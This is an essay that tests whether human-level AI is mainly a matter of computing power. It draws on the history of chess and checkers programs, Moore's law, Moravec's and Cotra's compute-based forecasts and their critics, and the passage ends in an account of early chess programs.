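# Is human-level AI a matter of computing power alone? The evidence from game-playing programs

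## The two claims and how a game-playing program works

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) means a computer system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, not just one game. People have long disagreed about whether more computing power is enough to build one. Computing power, or compute, is the number of operations a machine performs, per second or over a whole task. Some have argued that it is enough, because machines get faster every year and at some speed will reach human ability. Others answer that speed is the smaller part of the problem, and that we mainly lack knowledge of how to program such a system.

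Both sides cite games, especially chess. In 1997 Deep Blue, a chess machine built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. One side credits the machine's speed, while the other also credits the years of programming and the chess knowledge that went into it. Results in chess don't automatically apply to intelligence in general, because chess, unlike most of life, has fixed rules and a clear winner. But games have long records and a numerical scale of skill, so we can check how much hardware and how much method went into a given level of play.

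### Three claims about computing power

The claim that AI is a matter of computing power can mean three things, and much of the disagreement comes from people switching between these meanings.

The claim that human-level AI is a matter of computing power could mean that computing power is necessary, so that no program, however clever, reaches human level on a machine below a certain speed. Few people on either side would deny this. It could also mean that computing power is sufficient, so that enough of it produces human-level AI without further ideas. This claim is much stronger, but it is incomplete. A machine does nothing without a program, so anyone who defends the claim has to say which program the faster machine will run.

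Alan Turing devised a chess procedure before any computer could run it, so he worked out its moves by hand. According to Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, each move took 15 to 30 minutes and the procedure looked only two moves ahead. A computer of 2017 would need less than five milliseconds per move. That is at least 180,000 times faster, but the procedure would still choose the same weak moves. Extra speed improves its play only if the procedure can use it, for instance by looking further ahead.

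The other claim is that algorithms (the procedures that programs follow) matter, but growth in computing power sets the pace at which people find them. Fast, cheap machines let researchers run more experiments and make it worthwhile to try methods that would once have taken years to finish. If this is right, people could forecast AI from the growth in computing power, even though hardware alone never produces it.

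The familiar chess argument is that programmers spent decades adding chess knowledge to their programs. This is evidence against the claim that computing power alone is sufficient. It is only weak evidence against the claim about pace, because computers also got faster over those decades, and the advances in programming may have followed from the faster hardware. A proper test needs cases where programming and hardware did not advance together, such as an algorithm that would have run well on computers built decades before it was invented.

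Statistics over the whole history do not settle the matter either. Thompson and colleagues collected 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that differences in computing power account for 88% of the variation in playing strength. But computing power and playing strength rose together for sixty years, so the 88% also includes the effect of any improvement in method that arrived in step with faster machines. Thompson and colleagues argue that the relationship is causal, citing experiments in which engineers gave a system more computing time and got better results. Those experiments show that more computing power helps a given program, but they don't explain how people came to write it.

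### What Moore's law measures

The growth of computing power is usually called Moore's law, after Gordon Moore, who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) dealt with a narrower subject than speed, the number of components per chip that makes each component cheapest. Adding components spreads the cost of the package over more of them, but also makes more chips come out faulty. In 1965 the cheapest number was about 50. It had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore projected from five data points that it would reach 65,000 by 1975 (Computer History Museum, *1965*).

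Ten years later, Moore (1975) analysed the sources of this growth in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. He estimated that the number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. This was the largest of the three contributions, so a good deal of the hardware growth that people contrast with human ingenuity was itself a result of ingenuity. Moore thought this source was nearly exhausted, with perhaps a factor of four left, so he slowed his forecast to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade, which is the rate people now quote.

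Moore's law in its usual form concerns the number of transistors on a chip. It does not measure how fast a chip runs, what a calculation costs or how much computing power anyone uses, and these have followed different trends. For decades, smaller transistors could switch faster without drawing more power overall (a pattern called Dennard scaling), and processor clock rates also doubled about every two years. That stopped in 2005, according to the Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore’s Law* (2020). Since then, much of the gain in performance has come from processors working in parallel, which helps only programs that can divide their work among them.

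According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years, which is close to Moore's rate. The computing power used to train the largest language models has grown much faster, about fivefold a year since 2020. Most of the difference comes from higher spending. Developers buy more chips and run them for longer, and the cost of training has risen about 3.5-fold a year. Forecasts based on Moore's law therefore differ from forecasts based on spending, even if both use the word "compute".

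The transistor trend itself may not last. The industry analysts Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, write that improvement in scaling, power consumption and chip cost has "slowed to a crawl". Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There’s plenty of room at the Top*, had already argued that the most promising source of further speed was better software, algorithms and chip architecture.

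### How a program chooses a move

A chess program chooses a move by looking ahead. From the current position, it generates every legal move, then every legal reply to each, and so on. These positions form a branching structure called a tree, in which each position is a node and each level is a ply, meaning one move by one player. Examining the tree is called search.

Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chess chips, traces the basic scheme to a 1949 proposal by the mathematician Claude Shannon. Shannon's program stops searching at some depth, because the full tree is far too large, and uses an evaluation function to score each position at the end of the search. This function estimates, without looking further ahead, how good a position is for the computer. The score is usually in pawns, so +1 means the computer is about one pawn better off and −3 means it is about three pawns worse off. Most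 of a program's chess knowledge is in this function, as rules about what pieces are worth and which features of a position are good or bad.

The program then carries the scores back up the tree by a rule called minimax. On the computer's turn, a position gets the highest score among the positions that can follow it, because the computer will pick the best. On the opponent's turn, a position gets the lowest score, because the program assumes the opponent will pick the worst one for the computer.

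A tree of three plies is small enough to work by hand. Suppose that the computer has two moves, A and B. The opponent has two replies to each, and the computer then has two answers to each reply. That makes eight final positions, with these scores:

| Computer's move | Opponent's reply | Scores after the computer's two possible answers | Value of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +1, 0 | +1 |
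| A | A2 | +4, +2 | +4 |
| B | B1 | 0, −2 | 0 |
| B | B2 | +9, +6 | +9 |

The computer moves last, so each row is worth the higher of its two scores, shown in the right-hand column. The opponent chooses the reply. After A, the opponent prefers A1, worth +1, to A2, worth +4, so A is worth +1. After B, the opponent prefers B1, so B is worth 0. The computer therefore plays A. The +9 in the last row, perhaps from winning a queen, does not affect the choice because it happens only if the opponent blunders.

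The program can reach the same decision without scoring all eight positions. It works through the rows from the top. The first row shows that reply A1 limits the computer to +1. The first score in the second row is +4, so A2 is already better for the computer than A1. The opponent will avoid A2 whatever the other score is, so the program can skip the +2, and move A is worth +1. The program needs both scores in the third row, which show that the opponent has a reply to B that limits the computer to 0. That is worse than the +1 available from A, so the program can reject B and skip the last row. It has scored five positions instead of eight.

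This method is alpha-beta pruning. Once it finds one good refutation of a bad move, it does not look for others. How much it saves depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If the program goes through the same table from the bottom row to the top, reading each pair of scores from right to left, it skips nothing. With *b* moves in each position and a search *d* plies deep, plain minimax scores about *b*^*d* positions, and alpha-beta with the best ordering scores about *b*^(*d*/2). With ten moves in every position, the best ordering cuts a six-ply search from a million positions to something on the order of a thousand. For the same work, the program can look roughly twice as far ahead. This gain does not come from faster hardware, and almost none of it depends on facts about chess beyond a rough idea of which moves to try first, so it counts as neither speed nor domain knowledge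 (the facts and judgements about one field that people build into a program or that it learns).

The yardstick for comparing players, human or machine, is the Elo rating. It turns the difference between two ratings, *D*, into an expected score per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw one half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91. After each game, a player's rating moves up or down in proportion to the gap between the actual and expected results, so a strong player who only draws against a weak one loses points. The scale ranks players against each other and does not measure how far any of them is from perfect play. In the data of Thompson and colleagues, a tenfold increase in computing power is associated with about 242 more Elo points, so a doubling is associated with about 73. A player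 who gains 73 points on an equal opponent has an expected score of about 0.60.

### What unlimited speed would do

Shannon's program stops its search early only because it lacks the computing power to continue. If it could search every line to the end of the game, it could score the final positions by the rules of chess, with +1 if the computer has won, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Minimax would then give the true value of each position one ply before the end, then two plies before, and so on back to the position on the board. Hsu states that, with enough computing power, this three-valued scoring and minimax are enough to find the best move. The program would not need opening theory or the rule that a queen is worth more than a knight.

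Such a program would be perfect in the sense that it would never turn a won position into a draw, or a drawn one into a loss. It might still draw many games against strong opponents, because it rates all drawing moves equally and so would not favor one that sets a trap.

For chess, then, the claim of sufficiency is true, and the program that makes it true can be described on a page. The difficulty is the amount of computing power the program needs. In 1950 Shannon estimated the number of possible positions at about 10^43, a rough figure that left out positions after captures and promotions and included some illegal ones. Tromp (2025), in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, reports a much better estimate. He constructed a set of about 8.7 × 10^45 positions that is certain to contain every legal one, drew two million positions from it at random and, with help from other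 programmers, determined whether a real game could reach each of them. After a small correction for duplicates, he estimated that about 5.5% of the set is legal, or 4.82 × 10^44 positions, with a margin of error well under 1%.

Deep Blue searched a sustained 200 million positions a second. At that speed, a single visit to every legal position would take

4.8 × 10^44 ÷ (2 × 10^8) ≈ 2.4 × 10^36 seconds ≈ 7.6 × 10^28 years.

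To finish within one year, the machine would have to be 7.6 × 10^28 times faster, which is about 2^96, or 96 doublings. At one doubling every two years, that would take 192 years from 1997. Rounding the count down to 10^44 gives 94 doublings and 188 years, and even a tenfold error in the count would move the date by less than seven years. Spending more money would shorten the wait only a little. Hsu estimated that a buyer could have had a machine more than a hundred times faster than Deep Blue by installing more of the same chips, but a hundredfold speedup is fewer than seven doublings.

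The calculation underestimates the work in one respect, because it assumes that the program stores the value of every position it has finished with and so never has to work out the same position twice when different orders of moves lead to it. Such a table would have 4.8 × 10^44 entries. The calculation overestimates the work in another respect, because alpha-beta pruning can settle a game without visiting every position. It is hard to judge how much pruning matters for chess, which nobody has come near to solving, but there is a complete record for one popular game.

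### Checkers, where the computation finished

Checkers, or draughts on a 64-square board, has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. In *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007), Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta proved that the game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The group solved the game weakly, which means it found the result and a strategy that secures at least a draw from the starting position, without computing the value of every position that could arise.

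Their computers worked from both ends of the game. To build endgame databases, one program listed every position with one piece on the board and its result, then every position with two pieces, whose results follow from those already known, and continued up to ten pieces. The databases hold the exact results of 39 trillion positions, compressed into 237 gigabytes. Another program searched forward from the opening until each line of play reached a position in the databases. This happens fairly soon in checkers because players must capture when they can, which empties the board quickly.

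In the forward search, one program kept the outline of the proof and chose which position to examine next by proof-number search, which estimates how much work each unproven position still needs and picks the one likely to give a result with the least effort. It sent the chosen positions to other computers. Each computer first ran the group's playing program, Chinook, for about 15 seconds of alpha-beta search. If that proved nothing, a second program spent about 100 seconds on a memory-saving variant of proof-number search. The stored outline has about 10^7 positions, each backed by a search of about 10^7 more, so the forward search covered roughly 10^14 positions.

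Schaeffer and colleagues also estimated what each method would have required on its own. A database of the entire game would have needed about 10^18 bytes even with excellent compression, which they called impractical. Alpha-beta search alone would have had to examine about 10^21 positions and would have taken more than a lifetime, even on assumptions they called unreasonably optimistic. Neither method was feasible alone in 2007, but combining them, with proof-number search to direct the work, succeeded.

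The history of the project supports the claim that computing power is necessary. Work began in 1989 and used over 200 processors at its peak in 1992. It stopped in 1996, when the group had databases of all positions with up to eight pieces and still found the problem too hard. It resumed in 2001 because computers had improved so much that the eight-piece databases, which had taken seven years, now took one month. But the project also needed methods that it lacked in 1996. The memory-saving form of proof-number search comes from a 2002 thesis. Two members of the group published an improved way to handle draws by repetition, where the value of a position depends on the moves that led to it, in 2004. Faster machines may have prompted this work by making the goal seem achievable, but the record of the project does not show whether they did.

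Knowledge of checkers played a small part in the proof. The group gave the program one line of good play from the human literature to save time at the beginning, and it used Chinook's evaluations to decide what to examine first. Neither was essential. Opponents of the computing-power view often fail to distinguish algorithms from expert knowledge of the game. The checkers proof required people to supply a good deal of algorithm design but very little expert knowledge.

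Including the positions in its databases, the solution dealt with roughly one in every four million positions that exist. Nobody knows whether chess would allow a reduction of that size. If it did, solving chess would take about 22 fewer doublings of computing power, or 44 years of Moore's law at the usual rate of one doubling every two years. It would still take another 74 doublings, or 148 years.

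## Moravec's forecast: human-level machines once hardware matches the brain

Chess and checkers have a fixed number of positions, so dividing that number by a machine's speed gives a date. Human-level AI has no comparable number, so Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used the human brain as a yardstick. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated how many instructions per second a computer would need to do the brain's work. He then extrapolated the falling price of computing to the year when a cheap machine could run that fast.

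### From the retina to the brain

Moravec began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. It sends signals to the brain along a million fibers, each of which reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. By his estimate, the retina handles about ten images of a million points every second. Vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement in comparable video, so matching the retina takes

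100 instructions × 1,000,000 points × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The whole brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

This last multiplication is open to dispute. Moravec scales by volume, but by his own figures the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina (100 billion against 100 million). Scaling by neuron count would put the brain at 1 million MIPS, a third of what he credited to Deep Blue. His 1988 book *Mind Children* had put the requirement at 10 trillion operations a second, a tenth of the later figure. As with the count of chess positions, errors of this size move the date only modestly. If computing power doubles every two years, a hundredfold error shifts it by about 13 years.

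Moravec's more serious assumption is that software for the whole brain will be about as efficient as an edge detector. Dividing 100 million MIPS among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000 instructions a second. Moravec concedes that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. His figure is for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Engineers had written such programs for the retina's work, but nobody had written them for language, planning or most of what the rest of the brain does.

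### The date and the claim attached to it

The largest supercomputers of 1998 ran at a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to pass the brain's computing power within a decade. He didn't think that would matter much, because nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. He cared about when that much computing power would cost about $1,000.

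Computer power had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. AI programs in 1998 ran at up to 500 MIPS, nearly 18 doublings short of the 100 million MIPS that Moravec estimated would match the brain. Computers would reach that level in about 2016 if their power doubled every year, 2024 if it doubled every 18 months, and 2033 if it doubled every two years. Moravec forecast the 2020s, and wrote that home computers would have that much power before 2030.

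This forecast is about hardware, and Moravec did not promise a human-level machine in the year that the hardware became cheap. As discussed in the previous section, he thought the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power" (Moravec, 1998, in *Power and Presence*, a chapter of his book *Robot*). He compared computing power to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic was already under water, chess and theorem proving were the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination were the peaks. He expected the flood to cover the peaks within another half century, or by about 2048.

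### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

AI had achieved little by the 1990s despite decades of rapidly improving computers, which is a problem for the view that computing power sets the pace. Moravec answered that AI researchers had not had access to the added power. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, but the power available to an individual AI program stayed near 1 MIPS, which on his scale matches the brain of an insect.

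According to Moravec, the computers used in AI research got no faster between the mid-1960s and about 1990 because budgets per machine fell about as fast as the price of computing. In the mid-1960s American defense funding gave AI laboratories access to $10 million machines. The laboratories used $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. Around 1990 the machines could hardly get any cheaper, and researchers began to benefit from faster chips. Within a few years programs were reading printed text, recognizing speech and steering vehicles across the country.

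Chess was the exception. Computer companies lent their best machines to chess programmers throughout those thirty years because chess brought publicity, and the programs kept improving.

The contrast between chess and the rest of AI supports Moravec's argument, but it is a poor test because, as he acknowledges, chess attracted talented programmers and hardware designers as well as fast computers. Progress is also easier to achieve and measure in a game. Nobody in the 1970s tested what a translation group could do with a computer a thousand times faster.

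His examples from the 1990s are more informative because they show how speed changed the kind of program people wrote. When common computers reached 10 MIPS, good programs for reading printed text appeared, and they relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples. Speech recognition changed similarly. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, which understood any English speaker within a vocabulary of several thousand words, using word detectors it had learned from hundreds of hours of recordings. A hundredfold increase in speed let programs learn from data much of what programmers with 1 MIPS had to specify in advance. Computation could therefore supply some of the knowledge that skeptics of the hardware argument considered the missing part, once somebody had written a learning procedure.

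### Deep Blue as confirmation

Moravec also tested his estimate for the brain, 100 million MIPS, against chess. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions for each position they examined. At that rate, Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second would take about 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of his estimate for the brain. Deep Blue reached this speed only at chess, using special-purpose chips; as a general-purpose computer it ran at about 1,000 MIPS. Deep Blue and Kasparov were nearly equal, so by this reasoning Kasparov's brain was also doing the equivalent of 3 million MIPS at chess. Moravec thought it plausible that the best player in history could apply his brain to "the strange problems of chess" with an efficiency of 1/30, and he concluded that the match supported the retina estimate.

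The support is slight, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency independently. If a machine of 300,000 MIPS had matched him, the same reasoning would have given 1/300, which sounds no less plausible. The comparison could only have exposed a large underestimate of the brain's power, which would have shown up if chess machines had needed far more than 100 million MIPS to match a champion. Moravec also assumes that playing at Kasparov's level requires examining 200 million positions a second at 16,000 instructions each, but those figures describe the programs of the 1990s.

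### Where the software was to come from

Other advocates said explicitly that hardware would not be enough. The best known is Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of text- and speech-recognition systems. He predicts a "singularity" around 2045, when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and further change cannot be foreseen. In the early 2000s the computer scientist Jaron Lanier accused him and others of assuming that the software would somehow appear. Kurzweil replied in *One Half of an Argument*, published in the online magazine Edge. He agreed that sufficient hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and said that he had a plan for the software.

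Part of Kurzweil's answer was that programming was improving too. He estimated that the productivity of software development doubles about every six years, against about one year for the price-performance of processors. He based this largely on his own experience, writing that teams of three or four people now achieved in a few months what a dozen or more had needed a year or longer to do 25 years earlier. That is roughly a tenfold gain or a little more, which fits a doubling time of six or seven years. Over thirty years, though, a six-year doubling multiplies productivity by 32, while a one-year doubling multiplies computing power per dollar by about a billion. Kurzweil also mentioned speech-recognition software, which had fallen from $5,000 to $50 while its vocabulary grew from 1,000 words to 100,000. This is a poor measure of programming, since the newer product also ran on much faster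 computers.

Kurzweil's main source for the software was the brain, which he proposed to reverse engineer by scanning its regions in growing detail, modeling what each one computes and using the models in AI. He expected detailed models of all of its several hundred regions within thirty years. He cited the early success of Lloyd Watts, who had modeled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. A speech recognizer that used those models as its first stage could pick out one speaker against background noise.

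The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, took a similar position but offered less of a plan. He thought it probably foolish to expect human-level machines before the hardware matched the brain, and he expected that writing the software would still be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts". All three men considered brain-scale hardware a precondition, but they differed over how quickly the software would follow.

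### The objection that we lack the programs

John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence in the 1950s, doubted that hardware was what limited progress. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that in his opinion the computers of thirty years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". Most AI laboratories in 1977 used machines of about 1 MIPS. If McCarthy had those in mind, he and Moravec disagreed about the necessary speed by a factor of 100 million.

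His reason was that whenever a computer needs a great deal of computation to equal a person, its designers have not understood the mechanisms that make the person efficient. Chess programs played at grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". People divide a position into parts, analyze the parts separately and then consider how they interact. Chess programs treat the position as a whole, and so do thousands or millions of times as much work. This substitution had failed in Go, where programs were still very bad in 2007. He regretted that chess had turned into a contest, and compared this to geneticists breeding fruit flies for races instead of using them to study inheritance.

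If McCarthy was right, there has been a large hardware overhang since the 1970s, meaning that machines were already fast enough for human-level AI and only the algorithm was missing. His argument shows that Deep Blue's speed doesn't measure how much computation chess requires, which weakens Moravec's use of the match. But it doesn't show that there is a human-level program small enough for a 1977 computer. People play chess with little conscious calculation, though their neurons may still do a great deal of computation. A human-level program also has to hold a lot of knowledge about the world, and computers of that period had at most a few megabytes of main memory.

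Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a more moderate objection in *Technology Review* in 2011. They accepted that hardware might keep improving but disputed that software would keep up. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that reprints long passages from both sides, quotes their central claim: "To achieve the singularity, it isn't enough to just run today's software faster." They argued that smarter software requires a prior scientific understanding of human cognition, and that "we are just scraping the surface of this".

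AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, sets out the argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. Human-level software could come from understanding the brain in detail, finding some way to duplicate brains, or building an equivalent from scratch. For the first to happen by 2045, science would have to speed up enormously. Allen and Greaves thought it more likely to slow down, because the further scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the complexity brake. Breakthroughs in such fields are irregular and "don't arrive when predicted" (quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, a page of notes on the debate).

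In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had not read his 2005 book, which he had written partly to answer the charge that software was "stuck in the mud". *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* reprints passages in which he answers the claim that his trends are not physical laws. He compares technology to a gas, which behaves predictably as a whole even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. Single technology projects are likewise unpredictable, he argues, while price-performance follows a smooth curve. This is a fair defense of extrapolating the price of computing, for which there was a century of data, but it does little to support forecasts about software, for which he had no comparable curve, only his estimate of six years.

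Moravec's better argument was that the genome, which by his reckoning holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information, is far too small to specify the brain's 100 trillion connections one by one. The brain must therefore consist largely of repeated patterns, and the rest comes from learning, which machines can also do. This limits how long the description of a learning system has to be, but not how hard it is to find, since a short algorithm can take decades to discover.

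Fifteen years later, both sides look mistaken about the route. The systems that now write essays and computer code came mainly from training large artificial neural networks on data, which is a way of building an equivalent from scratch. Their designers borrowed a few general ideas from neuroscience, but they did not wait for the scientific understanding that Allen and Greaves thought necessary or use the region-by-region models that Kurzweil was counting on.

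### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, rebuilt Moravec's kind of forecast in a 2020 draft usually known as the biological anchors report. Her main change was to account for training. Moravec's number describes the computation a finished brain performs, but with present methods, training a program takes far more computation than running it. Cotra estimated how many operations it would take, with the algorithms of 2020, to train a "transformative" system, meaning one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

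She took several estimates from biology. A human brain that performs 10^15 operations a second for 10^9 seconds, about thirty years, performs 10^24 operations. All the nervous systems in the history of evolution performed something like 10^41. Between these extremes she placed estimates for training a neural network of about the brain's size, and another based on the size of the genome. She gave most weight to the neural network estimates. She gave about even odds that 10^35 operations would be enough.

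The forecast then compares two quantities for each future year:

operations a developer can afford = dollars spent × operations per dollar

operations required = requirement with 2020 algorithms ÷ algorithmic progress since 2020

Moravec's calculation lacked the last term. Suppose, in round numbers, that a billion dollars bought 10^26 operations in 2020 and that the requirement is 10^35. The gap is a factor of a billion, or about 30 doublings. A hundredfold rise in spending covers between six and seven of them and leaves about 23. If operations per dollar double every two and a half years, cheaper hardware closes the rest in 58 years, in 2078. If better algorithms also halve the requirement every two and a half years, the gap closes in 29 years, in 2049. These numbers are close to Cotra's central assumptions, and her median date was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

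Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2021 that a biological quantity puts no useful constraint on engineers who work in a different way. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would have forecast human-level AI for the year when engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought operations per second were not a much better basis for a forecast. Evolution is a far cruder designer than a human engineer, so the computation it used is a poor guide to what engineers will need. He also objected to treating algorithmic progress as a steady discount on the computation required. When a new kind of algorithm replaces an old one, the old one often can't do the same task with any realistic amount of computing power, so there is no fixed 2020 requirement to discount. And he pointed out that forecasts of this type tend to put human-level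 AI about thirty years ahead whenever people make them, as Cotra's did.

Some replies defended Moravec against Yudkowsky's claim that he had predicted human-level AI for about 2010. The dates in *Mind Children* are for hardware. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to be fast enough to match the brain before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. Whether he also predicted human-level machines by 2028 depends on how one reads a phrase in the book about "human equivalence".

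Another reply was that a forecaster should pay most attention to the input that changes most. Computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so computing power is the better guide even if it is not the only cause. A more detailed version holds that each algorithm benefits from extra computing power only within a certain range, and that new algorithms mostly extend this range. On this view, researchers find the next algorithm fairly soon after the hardware for it exists, so performance keeps following computing power. This assumes that one smooth relationship between computing power and performance continues across quite different algorithms, which is doubtful. Critics asked whether ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that worked from a small set of canned patterns, could ever rival a modern language model, however fast the computer.

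The replies justify a modest use of the anchors, but not much confidence in a particular decade. If evolution produced human intelligence with some amount of computation, that amount is a rough ceiling on what a competent search needs, so very late dates become less likely. But the anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, so the median depends heavily on how the forecaster weights them and on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, the two points on which Yudkowsky's criticism is strongest.

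### The forecast against a graphics card

Moravec's 1998 hardware forecast is now old enough to test. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the fastest consumer graphics card at the start of 2026, launched at $1,999, though shops have often charged more. American consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so the launch price is about $1,000 in 1998 dollars.

| | Moravec's figure for the brain | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
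| Speed | 100 trillion instructions per second | about 105 trillion floating-point operations per second, at peak |
| Memory | 100 million megabytes | about 32,000 megabytes |
| Price | about $1,000 | about $1,000 in 1998 dollars |
| Memory divided by speed | 1 second | about 0.0003 seconds |

Moravec was almost exactly right about speed and price, though he had to extend a trend across 27 years. But the two speeds are measured in different units. MIPS counts every instruction a processor carries out, including those that fetch data, compare numbers or jump to another part of the program. The card's figure counts only arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, and counts a multiplication combined with an addition as two operations, although the card does both in one instruction. The card reaches its peak speed only if thousands of arithmetic units do the same thing to different numbers at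 once. Edge detection and neural networks are well suited to this, but a program full of branching decisions may run at a small fraction of the peak speed. On the other hand, neural networks tolerate low precision, and the card works several times faster with less precise numbers. Allowing for all this might move the date by several years in either direction.

The forecast failed on memory. Moravec counted one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons. He noticed that the total in megabytes equaled his figure in MIPS, and that computers had kept roughly this ratio throughout their history. Graphics cards have not kept it, and the RTX 5090's memory falls short of his estimate for the brain by a factor of about 3,000, or between 11 and 12 doublings.

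The supercomputer Roadrunner reached 10^15 operations a second in 2008, ten times Moravec's figure for the brain and within the decade he had allowed, but no human-level program ran on it. That is evidence against any claim that this much computing power is sufficient, but not against Moravec's own claim, since he expected human-level AI only once researchers could afford the hardware.

There is evidence that affordable hardware did matter. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a neural network for less than a week on two gaming cards and won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The two cards together performed about 3 trillion operations a second, 3% of Moravec's estimate for the human brain. The basic training method dated from the 1980s, and fast, affordable hardware made it practical, together with a large collection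 of labeled photographs. Here the algorithm came before the hardware it needed, the reverse of the situation McCarthy described.

The owner of an RTX 5090 can now run a language model that converses and writes software, which no program could do in 1998. Developers train such models on large clusters of more powerful chips, much as Moravec foresaw when he wrote that supercomputers "at the factory" would do the learning and copy the results into cheaper machines. A single RTX 5090 running at peak speed would need about 300 years to perform 10^24 operations, the lowest of Cotra's anchors.

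## Chess programs from 1950 to 1990: fast search against chess knowledge

Moravec pointed out that before 1990 chess programmers had much faster machines than other AI researchers. The history of chess programs therefore shows how people used growing computing power when they could get it. For the first two decades, most chess programmers tried to manage with very little computing power.

### Shannon's two strategies

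*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) described two ways to look ahead. A type A program examines every legal move and every reply to a fixed depth, which programmers now call full-width search or brute force. A type B program plays out captures, checks and other forcing moves until the position settles down. It also searches selectively, using a quick test to discard moves that look pointless.

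Shannon expected a type A program to be slow and weak. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move and one reply lead to about 1,000 positions, and three moves by each side lead to about a billion. A computer that scored a position every microsecond, which was optimistic in 1950, would need more than 16 minutes per move. The program would also stop after three moves by each side, even in the middle of a queen exchange, when counting the pieces gives a misleading score.

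Human players clearly used a different method. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud while they chose a move. One of them considered 16 lines of play and 44 positions. If a master could choose a move after considering 44 positions, a program that examined a billion seemed to be using the wrong method.

According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, early programmers preferred type B because of de Groot's experiments and because they did not yet know about alpha-beta pruning. With the best move ordering, pruning reduces Shannon's billion positions to some tens of thousands, which his imaginary computer could score in less than a tenth of a second. His case against type A was sound for the algorithm he had, but a better algorithm removed most of it without any change in the hardware.

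### Programs that reasoned like masters

Alex Bernstein's group at IBM wrote the first complete chess program, which they described in 1958. It picked seven plausible moves in each position and looked four plies ahead, so it scored 7^4 = 2,401 positions instead of the roughly 800,000 in a full-width search. It took about eight minutes per move and played like a beginner. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wanted a program that chose good moves for the reasons a person would, such as protecting the king. Their program took more than an hour per move, according to *Computer Chess*, an article from about 1993 in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

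Selective search becomes less reliable with depth, because the test that picks which moves to examine can discard the best move at each ply. Suppose the test keeps the best move 95% of the time. Over a line of eight plies, it keeps every best move only about 66% of the time (0.95^8), and one omission can lose the game. A test that keeps more moves reduces the risk, but it also loses much of the time saved by searching selectively.

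Selective programs were nevertheless the strongest for a while. Mac Hack, which Richard Greenblatt and others wrote at MIT, used about fifty rules of thumb to choose moves, and in 1967 it became the first program to beat a person in a tournament. In a match from the same years, however, a selective program by Alan Kotok's group at MIT, backed by John McCarthy at Stanford, lost to a full-width program from a physics institute in Moscow. The Soviet program drew the two games in which it looked three plies ahead and won the two in which it looked five.

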